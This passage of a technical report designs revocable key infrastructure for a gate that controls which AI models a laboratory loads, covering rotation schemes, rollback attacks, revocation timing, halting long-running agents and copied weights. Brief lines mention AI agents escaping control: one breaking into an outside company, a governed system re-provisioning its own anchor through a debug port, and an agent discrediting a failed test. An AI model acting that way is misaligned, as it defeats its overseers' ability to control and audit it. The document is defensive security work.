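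The third rule serves the auditor better than any of the designs above, because the company cannot revoke the auditor's key. If the company proposes a second, friendlier auditor, the first has 30 days to sign a set that leaves the second out. But if a thief steals the auditor's key and the auditor no longer has a copy, nobody but the thief can remove it. Anyone who steals a single valid key can also block additions.

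An owner who stops using the old key after exactly 30 days may leave some verifiers behind. Hardaker and Kumari (2017), in *Security Considerations for RFC5011 Publishers*, calculated that the safe wait is much longer than most people would guess. An attacker can replay an old signed set, from before the new key existed, and so restart the timer. Suppose that signatures are valid for ten days and gates check every five:

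- On day 10, the attacker shows a gate the old set just before its signature expires.
- On day 15, the gate sees the current set and starts a new 30-day wait.
- On day 45, the wait ends, and the gate accepts the new key at its next check, by day 50.

If the laboratory dropped the old key on day 30, this gate would have no usable anchor. In a later version of the same document, Hardaker warns that the problem lasts until an administrator fixes it manually.

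In this design, if the owner of a domain revokes all its anchors and no anchor higher in the naming system covers the domain, resolvers treat it as though it had never had any. A gate that followed the same rule would load any model, so a laboratory that copies the design should make the gate refuse every model when it has no anchor.

### Spare slots in fuses

The designs described so far keep the root key in rewritable memory, but the first key in the boot chain has to be in hardware. Caliptra, the data-centre chip security block that *Mjolnir* scanned for bugs, allows limited replacement even in hardware. According to CHIPS Alliance, the industry group behind it, the boot code checks descriptors of the manufacturer's public keys against a hash in the fuses, much as the example laboratory's servers do. It then checks separate revocation fuses to see whether the key in use has been revoked.

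Caliptra has revocation fuses for elliptic-curve keys and for two post-quantum types, LMS and ML-DSA. A chip that can verify signatures from more than one algorithm can switch to another if one is broken, which most fixed anchors cannot do. Burning a fuse is permanent, so restoring a backup cannot reinstate a revoked key.

Suppose the laboratory's chip has four slots, for keys A to D. When A is stolen or due for rotation, the laboratory burns A's revocation bit and signs with B. It can replace the key this way three times. If D is then stolen, it needs new chips. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* describes the same limit for devices without a network connection, which can use only the spare keys that the manufacturer put in protected memory.

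All four private keys have to exist before anyone burns the hash, so the laboratory may have to guard D for ten years before using it. If one safe holds all the spares, a burglar can take them together. The laboratory should also check which programs can burn the revocation bits. If any validly signed firmware can, a thief with A can revoke B, C and D, leaving the stolen key as the only one that works. An operator could permanently remove an auditor's slot in the same way. The DNS rule that only a key's own signature can revoke it would prevent both, but the laboratory could then never revoke a key it had lost.

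### Physical re-provisioning

If a thief has every key, the laboratory can still go to the machines and install a new anchor. *T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a chip normally gets its first anchor. Before the chip goes on sale, a provisioning service burns in a private key that identifies the device and a public key used to check its firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes burning in keys through a debug port and allows companies to program different groups of fuses at different stages of a chip's life. A laboratory could therefore leave one group of fuses blank for a later root key. Without blank fuses, it has to replace the chip or the whole server.

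Some chips also require a signature to change owners. Under OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the chip's maker or current owner must endorse a new owner's keys. If the current owner's key is stolen, it can't securely authorize a replacement, because the thief can endorse new keys too. The maker could endorse new keys for a laboratory that has lost its own. But the maker, or anyone who steals the maker's key, could also endorse a new owner that nobody requested.

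Re-provisioning does not depend on the old root keys, so it works after any loss or theft, even if a quorum of keys is stolen. It would be unworkable for millions of cars, but in a laboratory with forty gates, two people from different organisations could visit each server, install the new key, request an attestation and compare the key's hash with a printed copy.

The operator controls the building and could use the same procedure to remove the auditor. The auditor can insist on attending, put seals on the servers, and reject any attestation that shows an unexpected root key. Someone should also check the cables, because a debug adapter left plugged into a networked computer may let the governed system carry out the procedure.

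### The designs compared

| Design | Planned rotation | One stolen key | Stolen quorum | Lost keys | Operator wants the auditor removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency key | Either key signs | Owner recovers the gates it reaches before the thief | Manual repair if the thief has both keys | Contingency key replaces a lost operational key | Holder of the operational key can do it alone |
| Old and new quorums | Both quorums sign | Owners vote it out | Manual repair | Three of five keys are enough | Needs a quorum |
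| Hashes of the next keys | Rotation keys sign | Rotation keys replace a signing key | Recovers from stolen signing keys, not from a stolen quorum of rotation keys | Recovers from lost signing keys; stuck without enough rotation keys | Needs a quorum of rotation keys |
| Waiting period | New key works after 30 days or more | Stand-by key takes over | Recovers if one key is safe | Stand-by key takes over, but nobody can revoke the lost key | Only the auditor's own key can revoke itself |
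| Fuse slots | Possible until the slots run out | Next slot takes over | New chips if the thief has every slot's key | Next slot takes over | Anyone who can burn the auditor's fuse can do it, permanently |
| Re-provisioning | Visit to every gate | Visit to every gate | Visit to every gate | Visit to every gate | Operator can do it, but attestation may reveal it |

For a laboratory with a few dozen gates, a mixed quorum that publishes hashes of its next keys is probably the best main design. It survives the theft of all the signing keys, and no single organisation can remove another. The laboratory could add a waiting period for membership changes, which are seldom urgent, so that an outgoing auditor has time to object or go to court. Emergency replacements would skip the wait but could not change the auditor's entry. The laboratory would visit the machines only if these measures failed.

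### What the gate has to store and check

A gate with a fixed anchor can read the same key every time it starts. A gate with a replaceable anchor needs a stored record of which key is current, fresh information about revocations, a clock or counter, and a rule for what to do when it is offline.

An attacker can roll back the stored state. Suppose that version 7 of the root file includes a stolen key and version 8 revokes it. An attacker with administrator rights restores last month's backup on a gate server and blocks the download of version 8. The gate now has version 7, with genuine signatures, and accepts the stolen key again until version 7 expires. Secure boot does not catch this because the gate program is unaltered. The gate's rule against older versions does not help either, because the gate compares new files with its stored version, which the attacker has replaced.

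The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a piece of hardware memory whose value can only rise. The gate saves version 8 and then raises the counter to 8. Each time it starts, it refuses to run if the file's version is lower than the counter. The gate saves the file first because, if it raised the counter and then lost power before saving, it could not run at the next start. If it loses power after saving the file but before raising the counter, it can raise the counter at the next start.

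Fuses can serve as a counter, but they run out. According to CHIPS Alliance, the maximum value of Caliptra's security version number depends on how many of the chip's fuses are reserved for it. If each increase burned one fuse, 64 fuses would last 32 years for a root file that changes every six months, but only about five months for release certificates issued three times a week, so the laboratory would need a rewritable counter for the certificates.

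A mistake in comparing versions can also let an old one through. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that checks software packages before installing them on robots. The robot's operator revokes a publisher by deleting its key from a list on each machine. The gate refused all 1,000 packages from revoked publishers but only 966 of 1,000 outdated packages. The other 34 got through because stray spaces and suffixes in their version names caused errors in the comparison. The Update Framework avoids this problem by using whole numbers for versions.

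The counter hardware can fail too. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) is the first public security analysis of replay-protected counters in PCs on the market. The researchers found flaws in a leading supplier's memory chips and in AMD's controllers that let someone with physical access make a machine accept old state. Two AMD desktops without such counters appeared to have no rollback protection. The researchers informed the manufacturers, but none committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft, whose PIN login depends on this protection, raised its recommended minimum PIN length.

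A locked server room keeps out most people who could exploit such flaws, but not the operator. The laboratory should therefore keep a second record of the current root version outside the building. When a gate starts, it can send the log's witnesses a nonce to sign together with the latest root version. An attacker would then have to both defeat the counter and corrupt several witnesses.

Counters and stored files cannot help with a revocation that never arrives. A gate can limit the damage by requiring a signed statement of the latest root version that is no more than T old. The compromise window is then at most

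detection time + decision time + T

If T is one day and the owners take nine days to notice a theft and one more to sign the revocation, the window is at most 11 days. Reducing T to an hour would shorten the window by less than a day, so this laboratory would gain more from faster detection.

Somebody has to sign these statements at least once every T, and using a root key for this would expose it too often. The Update Framework uses a timestamp key for the similar task of confirming that its list of software files is current. That key stays online and has very little power. A thief who had such a key could keep falsely telling gates that version 7 is the latest, but could not install a new root. The expiry date in the root file limits how long this can last.

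Expiry dates require a clock. An attacker who sets the clock back can make the gate accept expired files, and one who sets it forward can make the gate refuse good files. The Update Framework lists incorrect clocks among its open questions. The gate can use the time signed by the witnesses, as it does for release certificates, or a nonce, which needs no clock.

A gate that cannot get a fresh statement should refuse to load new models, but it can let the current model run until its certificate expires. If it shut the model down immediately, anyone who could cut a network cable could stop the service. The log should keep recording throughout. These rules suit servers that are rarely offline. For robots that work without a network, revocation takes effect only when someone brings the new list to each machine.

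### What stays fixed

| Design | What the design cannot replace |
|---|---|
| Contingency key | The rule that either key can replace both |
| Old and new quorums | The first root file, which has to come with the gate |
| Hashes of the next keys | The first event, and each set of next keys once the owner has published its hashes |
| Waiting period | The length of the wait, and the first anchor, which someone installs by hand |
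| Fuse slots | The boot code, the hash of the key descriptors and the number of slots |
| Re-provisioning | The chip's rules for its debug port, and the maker's key if the chip accepts its endorsements |

Each design also depends on the code that enforces its rules. Someone who can install a different gate program can shorten the waiting period or reduce the number of signatures required. In the example laboratory, secure boot checks that program, so the key hash in the fuses is still a fixed anchor beneath the replaceable root key.

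That fixed anchor's private key signs firmware only a few times a year and can stay offline in between, whereas the original root key has to sign a new list whenever a key holder leaves. But anyone who steals the firmware key can sign firmware that accepts a gate with different replacement rules. If the chip has no spare slots for a new key, the laboratory will then have to replace its servers.

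## Carrying out a revocation: deployed devices, past records and past releases

Once the owners of an anchor have signed its replacement, they must deliver it to every device that trusts the old one. They must also decide which of the old key's signatures still count, and what to do about the models and agents approved with them. Two widely used anchors changed on a published schedule in 2026, so there is now good evidence about how such delivery goes.

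### The DNS root key

Resolvers that check signatures in the domain name system start from a single public key, managed by ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes how ICANN and the registry company Verisign prepared to change it. ICANN generated the new key in mid-2024 and published it in the root zone, the top level of the naming system, on January 11, 2025. The old key's signature covered the new key, so resolvers could begin to trust it after the usual 30 days, on February 10, 2025, according to slides from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators. But ICANN kept signing with the old key until October 11, 2026, 21 months after publishing the new one, and plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

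The overlap was so long because no higher key can authenticate the root key. Huston (2026) explains in *Rolling the Root Key* that ICANN has no convenient way to get a new root key into every resolver quickly, so it uses each key for years and introduces its successor slowly. ICANN had meant to change the key every three years, but the pandemic delayed this by disrupting the ceremonies at which people sign with it. ICANN then generated a key in 2023 and had to retire it because the security modules holding it had reached the end of their manufacturer's support. A laboratory should check how long its modules will have support before it generates a key that it hopes to use for a decade.

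When querying the root servers, many resolvers report which root keys they trust. By March 2025, up to 90% of those reporting had the new key. By July 2026, 16 months later, the share had risen only a few percentage points, to above 95%.

These reports leave out resolvers that do not send them, and they count a resolver that serves millions of people the same as one on a laptop. Huston tried to count users, with a measurement system run by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. The system used online advertisements to make people's devices look up test names. A resolver that supports the test answers one name only if it trusts a given key, and another only if it does not. In late April 2026, about 12% of the users behind signature-checking resolvers appeared to have the new key and 7% appeared not to. The test gave no clear result for the rest.

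Huston doubts these results. The test treats a failed lookup as a signal, but a device that gets a failure usually asks another resolver, which may give a different answer. A lookup can also pass through several resolvers that the user never sees. Five months before the switch, the two methods gave very different estimates of how ready the internet was.

In 2017, contradictory reports delayed the first root key change by a year. Wessels and Arends recall that the organisers used the time to contact software makers and operators who had not added the new key. Before the 2026 change, ICANN (2026) warned in May that resolvers without the new key might be unable to look up names after the switch. On October 15 it announced that the switch had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's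 domain registry. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) treated the change as one most readers would not have noticed.

The old keys have been harder to remove. In July 2026, about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still listed the root key that ICANN had revoked in 2019. Huston suspects the cause is operating-system packages that include outdated anchors. ICANN marks an old key as revoked for a while and then drops it from the published set, so a resolver installed later from such a package never receives the revocation. The example laboratory could make the same mistake by building a new gate server from an old disk image. It should rebuild its images after every revocation and keep revocation notices available permanently.

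### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

Secure Boot on a PC relies on a short hierarchy of keys. The Platform Key, which manufacturers mishandled in the PKfail case, controls who may install a Key Exchange Key. The holder of a Key Exchange Key can update the list of signers whose startup software the machine accepts and the list of startup software it must refuse. Most Windows PCs had Microsoft certificates from 2011, which expired in stages (Windows Latest, 2026).

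| 2011 certificate | Expiry in 2026 | What its key signs |
|---|---|---|
| Key Exchange Key | June 24 | Changes to the two lists |
| UEFI certificate | June 27 | Other companies' startup software |
| Windows production certificate | October 19 | Windows' own startup software |

Microsoft began replacing the expiring certificates in 2024, mostly through ordinary Windows updates. Each PC had to restart several times because it had to store the new certificates before it could run startup software signed under them. Some PCs also needed new firmware from their manufacturer. In June 2026 Microsoft pushed the certificates to all eligible PCs hours before the first expiry date, but a substantial number still did not have them afterwards. The update caused problems on some combinations of device and firmware, so Microsoft paused it for those. HP admitted that some of its April firmware updates had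 trapped business PCs in a loop of requests for their disk recovery keys.

A PC that missed the deadline still starts, because its list of accepted signers still includes the 2011 certificates and the signatures on its existing startup software remain valid. It can also install the new certificates late, because Microsoft signed that update with the old Key Exchange Key before June 24 and PCs still accept it.

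Microsoft can no longer sign new revocations with the 2011 key, and a PC without the 2023 certificates does not recognise the key that replaced it. Microsoft calls this condition a "degraded security state", according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices*. The machine works normally but gets no new protection for its startup process.

BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023, bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines by exploiting flaws in older startup programs whose signatures were still accepted. Microsoft stopped it by adding those programs to Secure Boot's list of blocked software. If somebody finds another flaw like this, PCs without the new certificates will keep accepting the vulnerable program.

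Some PCs will never get the certificates. Dell provides no firmware updates for models whose service life ended before 2026, and HP excludes business PCs from 2018 and earlier. Windows 10 machines get the certificates only if their owners have enrolled in Microsoft's extended update programme.

A DNS resolver that missed the change to the new root key stops working, and its users complain until somebody repairs it. A PC that missed the new certificates still starts, so its owner has little reason to act, although Windows shows a warning in its security settings. Microsoft could hardly have let millions of PCs stop working, but a gate that controls AI releases should fail closed, as the resolver does, and alert the people responsible for it.

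### What planned changes show about emergencies

Both organisations still controlled the old key and used it to introduce the new one. As far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to stop them. After a theft, the old key's signature no longer shows who sent the message, and the thief has a reason to block the real replacement. The uneventful key change on October 11 is therefore weak evidence that ICANN could replace a stolen root key.

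The consequences of a root key theft depend on when it happens. From February 2025, most resolvers trusted both the old key and the new one. If a thief had copied the old key in the summer of 2026, ICANN could have revoked it and signed with the new one at once, and about 95% of reporting resolvers would have been ready. After ICANN revokes the old key in January 2027, resolvers will trust only one root key until ICANN introduces another and they have waited 30 days. A theft in that period could force operators to repair resolvers by hand. A laboratory can avoid such a period by always keeping a stand-by key.

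Planned changes are better evidence about devices that fall behind. A resolver that did not pick up a key in 21 months will not pick one up automatically in a day, so automatic updates in an emergency could achieve roughly the uptake of a planned change at best. Publicity might persuade some operators to update their devices by hand, but others will not hear about it or will no longer have anyone who knows how the device works. Microsoft's rollout also revealed faulty firmware while there was time to pause. In an emergency, the company would have had to choose between breaking those PCs and leaving them vulnerable.

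The example laboratory can learn more from a rotation if it uses it to rehearse a theft. Once a year, the staff could treat the current signing keys as stolen and recover with the rotation keys alone. Someone could also disconnect one of the forty gates without telling the rest of the staff, to see how long they take to notice that it still has the old root file.

### Which old signatures still count

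A signature does not show when it was made, because the signer writes the date into the document before signing it. A thief who copies the auditor's key today can sign a test report dated last March, and the signature will be valid. If verifiers reject only reports dated after the revocation, the thief will choose an earlier date. Rejecting everything the key ever signed, as with a burn token, would also discard years of genuine reports.

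The date therefore has to come from a party without the key. Sello, the protocol in which outside services sign receipts for an agent's calls, uses the time at which a public log recorded each receipt. Figuera gives every revoked key an entry in a table with a time, revoked_at. A receipt from that key is acceptable only if

t_log < revoked_at

where t_log is the log's time, whatever date the service wrote in the receipt. Figuera knows of no earlier system for agent receipts, and no transparency log in use, that decides revocation this way. Receipts logged before the cut-off stay valid, so retiring a key does not wipe out its history.

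The laboratory can apply the rule to the auditor's reports. Suppose its witnesses countersign the log's root and the time every hour. If a report is missing from the 2 p.m. root and present in the 3 p.m. root, it entered the log between 2 and 3 p.m.

Suppose a thief copies the auditor's key on day 10, and the auditor discovers this on day 25. The log contains reports signed with the key on days 5, 15 and 30.

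| Logged on | If revoked_at is day 25 | If revoked_at is day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Day 15 | Accepted, although the thief may have signed it | Rejected, although the auditor may have signed it |
| Day 30 | Rejected | Rejected |

If the laboratory uses the date of discovery, it accepts up to 15 days of forgeries, a gap Figuera acknowledges. Day 10 is the better choice when investigators can establish it. The auditor can then find the genuine reports from days 10 to 25 in its own files and sign them again with a new key.

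Copying a key need not leave a trace, so often nobody can date the theft. Suppose the investigators know only that the key was safe on day 3, when two people last checked the module that holds it. The thief could have signed anything logged since then. The report from day 5 is therefore also in doubt, although it is genuine, and a strict verifier would reject all three reports. If nobody had ever checked the module, every report logged since the auditor generated the key would be in doubt.

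Figuera's table has room for only one date per key. The laboratory could record two: the last day the key was known to be safe (L) and the day its compromise was discovered (D). Verifiers would accept reports logged before L, reject those logged from D onwards, and ask for other evidence about those in between. That evidence could be a copy the auditor kept or a repeat of the test on the same weights.

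Until then, no release should rely on a pass that is in doubt, but a failure should still lead to a new test even if it is in doubt. Otherwise an agent could get a failed test ignored just by making people suspect a theft.

The auditor can narrow the doubtful period by comparing the log each week with its own list of reports. If the thief had logged a forged report on day 15, a check on day 21 would have found it, four days before the actual discovery. If the gate demands proof that a report is in the log, the thief cannot avoid the check by keeping the forged report out of it. But the check will not expose a thief who has copied the key but not yet used it.

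Whoever sets revoked_at can void every report the auditor has made by choosing an early enough date. The laboratory should therefore require the same votes to set the date as to remove the auditor. The rule can also invalidate receipts from honest signers. Figuera lets services submit receipts in the background, so a receipt signed just before the cut-off may reach the log just after it and fail. The auditor should treat a report as issued only when the log has returned its proof.

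### Reissuing audit certificates

The certificate from an attested audit depends on hardware keys as well as the auditor's. Imamura explains that it does not need a nonce because it describes a completed computation and many verifiers can use it later. It remains valid as long as the manufacturer trusts the version of the platform that issued it. If somebody finds a flaw, the manufacturer can release repaired firmware and revoke the old version. Every certificate issued under that version then becomes invalid, including those for audits that nobody tampered with.

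Log time helps little here, because the flaw was usually in the platform from the start and nobody knows when the first attacker found it. This is the same as the case where the theft date is unknown, with L as early as the day the machine went into service.

Somebody therefore has to repeat the computation on the repaired platform, which for a model means rerunning the tests on the same weights file. If the laboratory has twelve models in service and each test takes 14 hours on one machine, the work takes a week on that machine or 14 hours on twelve. The rerun is possible only if the laboratory kept the exact weights and the auditor kept the test program. If the test questions have leaked, the auditor needs new ones, and a model that passed before may fail.

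A program such as the gate also needs a new build certificate, so the laboratory has to build it again. If the new build differs at all from the running gate, the laboratory has to install it on every server. Imamura notes that a reproducible build avoids this installation, because the second build produces the same file and only the certificate changes.

Firmware updates cannot repair some platforms. In AMD's Milan processors, for example, the extracted root seed is fixed in the chip. Imamura also describes TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from current platforms by connecting equipment costing less than $1,000 to the machine's memory. In such cases the auditor should repeat the tests on different hardware, in a building the laboratory does not control.

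The laboratory also needs a rule for models already in service when their certificates fail. While the auditor repeats the tests, the laboratory can let these models run for a limited time, say a week, but load nothing new, as it can when a gate loses its connection. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, a week may be too long.

### Stopping agents that are already at work

Revoking a permission does not necessarily stop work already started under it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent acts under a source of permission, which the paper calls a root. The agent reserves something with an outside provider and puts a message in a queue. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its process has ended. Another worker later picks up the message and completes the reservation.

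Each of the operator's checks was accurate, but none covered the queue. Cancellation in common agent protocols is only a request, and revoking a token does not stop an operation that no longer checks it. Killing the other worker would also be a poor solution, because it may also be doing legitimate work under root B.

Zhu and Wang define a stricter goal, root-scoped quiescence, and give a three-stage procedure for reaching it. The goal is met when the revoked root can no longer cause any new protected action and there is an exact record of every relevant action it caused before the barriers were in place.

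1. The root cut. A central ledger retires the current version of the root, and from then on nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. The ledger also freezes two lists, of the systems the agents can reach and of the messages still in transit between them.
2. The fences. Each provider installs a barrier at the last point where it can still refuse an action. It rejects anything that arrives under the retired root after the barrier, and signs a receipt for anything it accepted earlier.
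3. The accounting. Every task, credential, queue entry and scheduled job under the old root must end, match a receipt, or switch to another root that independently permits it. Every message in transit must match exactly one acceptance, rejection or expiry.

A verifier then returns one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. If a provider does not reply, the verdict is indeterminate, no matter how long the verifier waits.

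Suppose one of the laboratory's agents has scheduled a payment for Friday, and the laboratory revokes the agent's root on Wednesday. Revoking the root stops the agent from arranging more payments, but the bank already has this one. The bank will refuse it on Friday if it installs its fence on Thursday. If it doesn't install the fence until Saturday, the money will already be gone, and the laboratory will get a receipt showing the amount and the recipient.

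The guarantee depends on nine assumptions, and two more ensure that the procedure eventually finishes. Some are ordinary, such as unforgeable signatures and records that survive a crash. Others demand much more of the laboratory. Its list has to include every system that work under the old root can reach, so it has to calculate that reach completely. Every provider needs a working fence, and every permission needs a record of its source. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that breaks into a company outside the list, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. If a provider offers no way to query, block or expire old work, the laboratory can never get a verdict of quiescent that covers that provider.

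Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 simulated runs without real providers, and all 17 ended as they had predicted. A scheduled action still went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that used only the root cut. The action failed in the runs that added fences, including one with a restart and one with an outdated process. A separate checker accepted the records of all 17 runs and rejected all 44 deliberately altered versions. The runs are good evidence that the stages work together, but they do not show how many providers would install fences or how quickly.

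Someone who steals the root key may have issued permissions before the root cut. These permissions end with the old root as long as the records show where they came from. The thief must not be able to write to the ledger, so the laboratory should authorise the cut with the rotation keys.

### Weights that somebody has copied

Quiescence covers future actions. Zhu and Wang state that it does not include undoing actions a provider accepted before its fence or erasing information someone has already seen. Model weights belong in the second category, because anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without going through the laboratory's gate.

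How much a revocation achieves depends on where the model is. On the laboratory's own servers, the gate can block the model from loading again, and staff can stop the copies already running, which immediately cuts off customers who use the model over the internet. A company that has downloaded the weights can verify a signed revocation notice and delete them, but doing so is voluntary, and anyone who stole the weights will ignore the notice.

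Even a company willing to comply may miss a copy. If the notice identifies the model by its hash, that hash will not match a compressed or retrained version. The notice should therefore list the known derived versions and include a request that recipients trace any others they have made.

Encryption can reduce the number of copies. The laboratory can send a customer encrypted weights and release the decryption key only to protected hardware that attests to running an approved gate. After a revocation, the laboratory withholds the key, and the model cannot restart on those machines. This works until somebody extracts the decrypted weights or the hardware's keys. Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to operate could in principle also stop copies from running, but no such chips are in general use.

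The laboratory cannot undo the release of weights, so it should make that release harder to approve than any other. The gate could accept three of five signatures for running a model on the laboratory's own servers, while a separate gate on the outgoing network could require four of five signatures and a waiting period before any weights leave. This would give the key holders more time to discover a theft before its consequences become permanent.

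### A response plan for the example laboratory

Suppose the laboratory uses a mixed quorum with published hashes of its next keys. On day 25 it learns that a thief has copied three of the five root signing keys and the key the auditor uses to sign reports. The rotation keys are in separate safes and appear untouched. People should carry out the following steps on machines that the laboratory's agents have never maintained.

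1. **Hold new releases.** Any one of the laboratory, the auditor and the regulator can do this within minutes. The laboratory also stops issuing new permissions to agents and blocks weights from leaving the building. The log keeps running, and the witnesses countersign its current state so that nobody can alter the evidence unnoticed.
2. **Check what is running.** Staff request an attestation from all forty gates and compare the gate program, the root file and the model's hash with copies that the auditor and the key holders kept themselves. They shut down any model that does not match, which needs no one's approval.
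3. **Date the theft.** The auditor compares the log with its own list of reports, and the investigators look for the last day on which somebody can show that the keys were safe. Here that is day 3. If they cannot agree on a date within a day, they use the earliest plausible one and go on to the next step.
4. **Replace the root keys.** Three of the five rotation keys sign a new root file. It removes the old signing keys, revokes the auditor's key as of day 3, names its successor and contains the hashes for the following rotation. Each organisation reads the whole file and confirms its own hashes before signing.
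5. **Deliver the file and count the gates.** Each gate has to prove within a day that it uses the new file. Staff disconnect any that does not, and two people from different organisations visit it. A gate that does not reply counts as a failure.
6. **Stop work under the old root.** The laboratory makes the root cut and asks each provider to install a fence. It disconnects its agents from providers with an indeterminate verdict and asks those providers to search for scheduled work by hand.
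7. **Review approvals logged since day 3.** The auditor starts with models that have access to payments or other sensitive tools, and repeats any test it cannot confirm from its own files. The key holders issue new release certificates with higher version numbers. If the theft also involved a flaw in the protected hardware, the auditor has to repeat the older attested audits as well.
8. **Trace the weights.** The laboratory lists every transfer since day 3, sends recipients a signed notice and tells the regulator which copies it cannot account for. It plans on the assumption that those copies will stay in use.
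9. **Lift the hold.** Three of the new signing keys approve this once every gate has either confirmed the new root file or gone out of service, and no provider still has a verdict of not quiescent. Models whose tests the auditor has yet to repeat remain on hold individually.

The laboratory deals with the running models before the root keys because the thief may already have used the stolen keys to load a model, and a new root file does not remove a model from memory. It replaces the root before it deals with the agents because the thief could otherwise sign new permissions as fast as the providers blocked the old ones. If the investigators find that the thief also has three of the rotation keys, step 4 is no longer safe, and the laboratory has to keep the hold in place and install a new anchor by hand at each of the forty servers.
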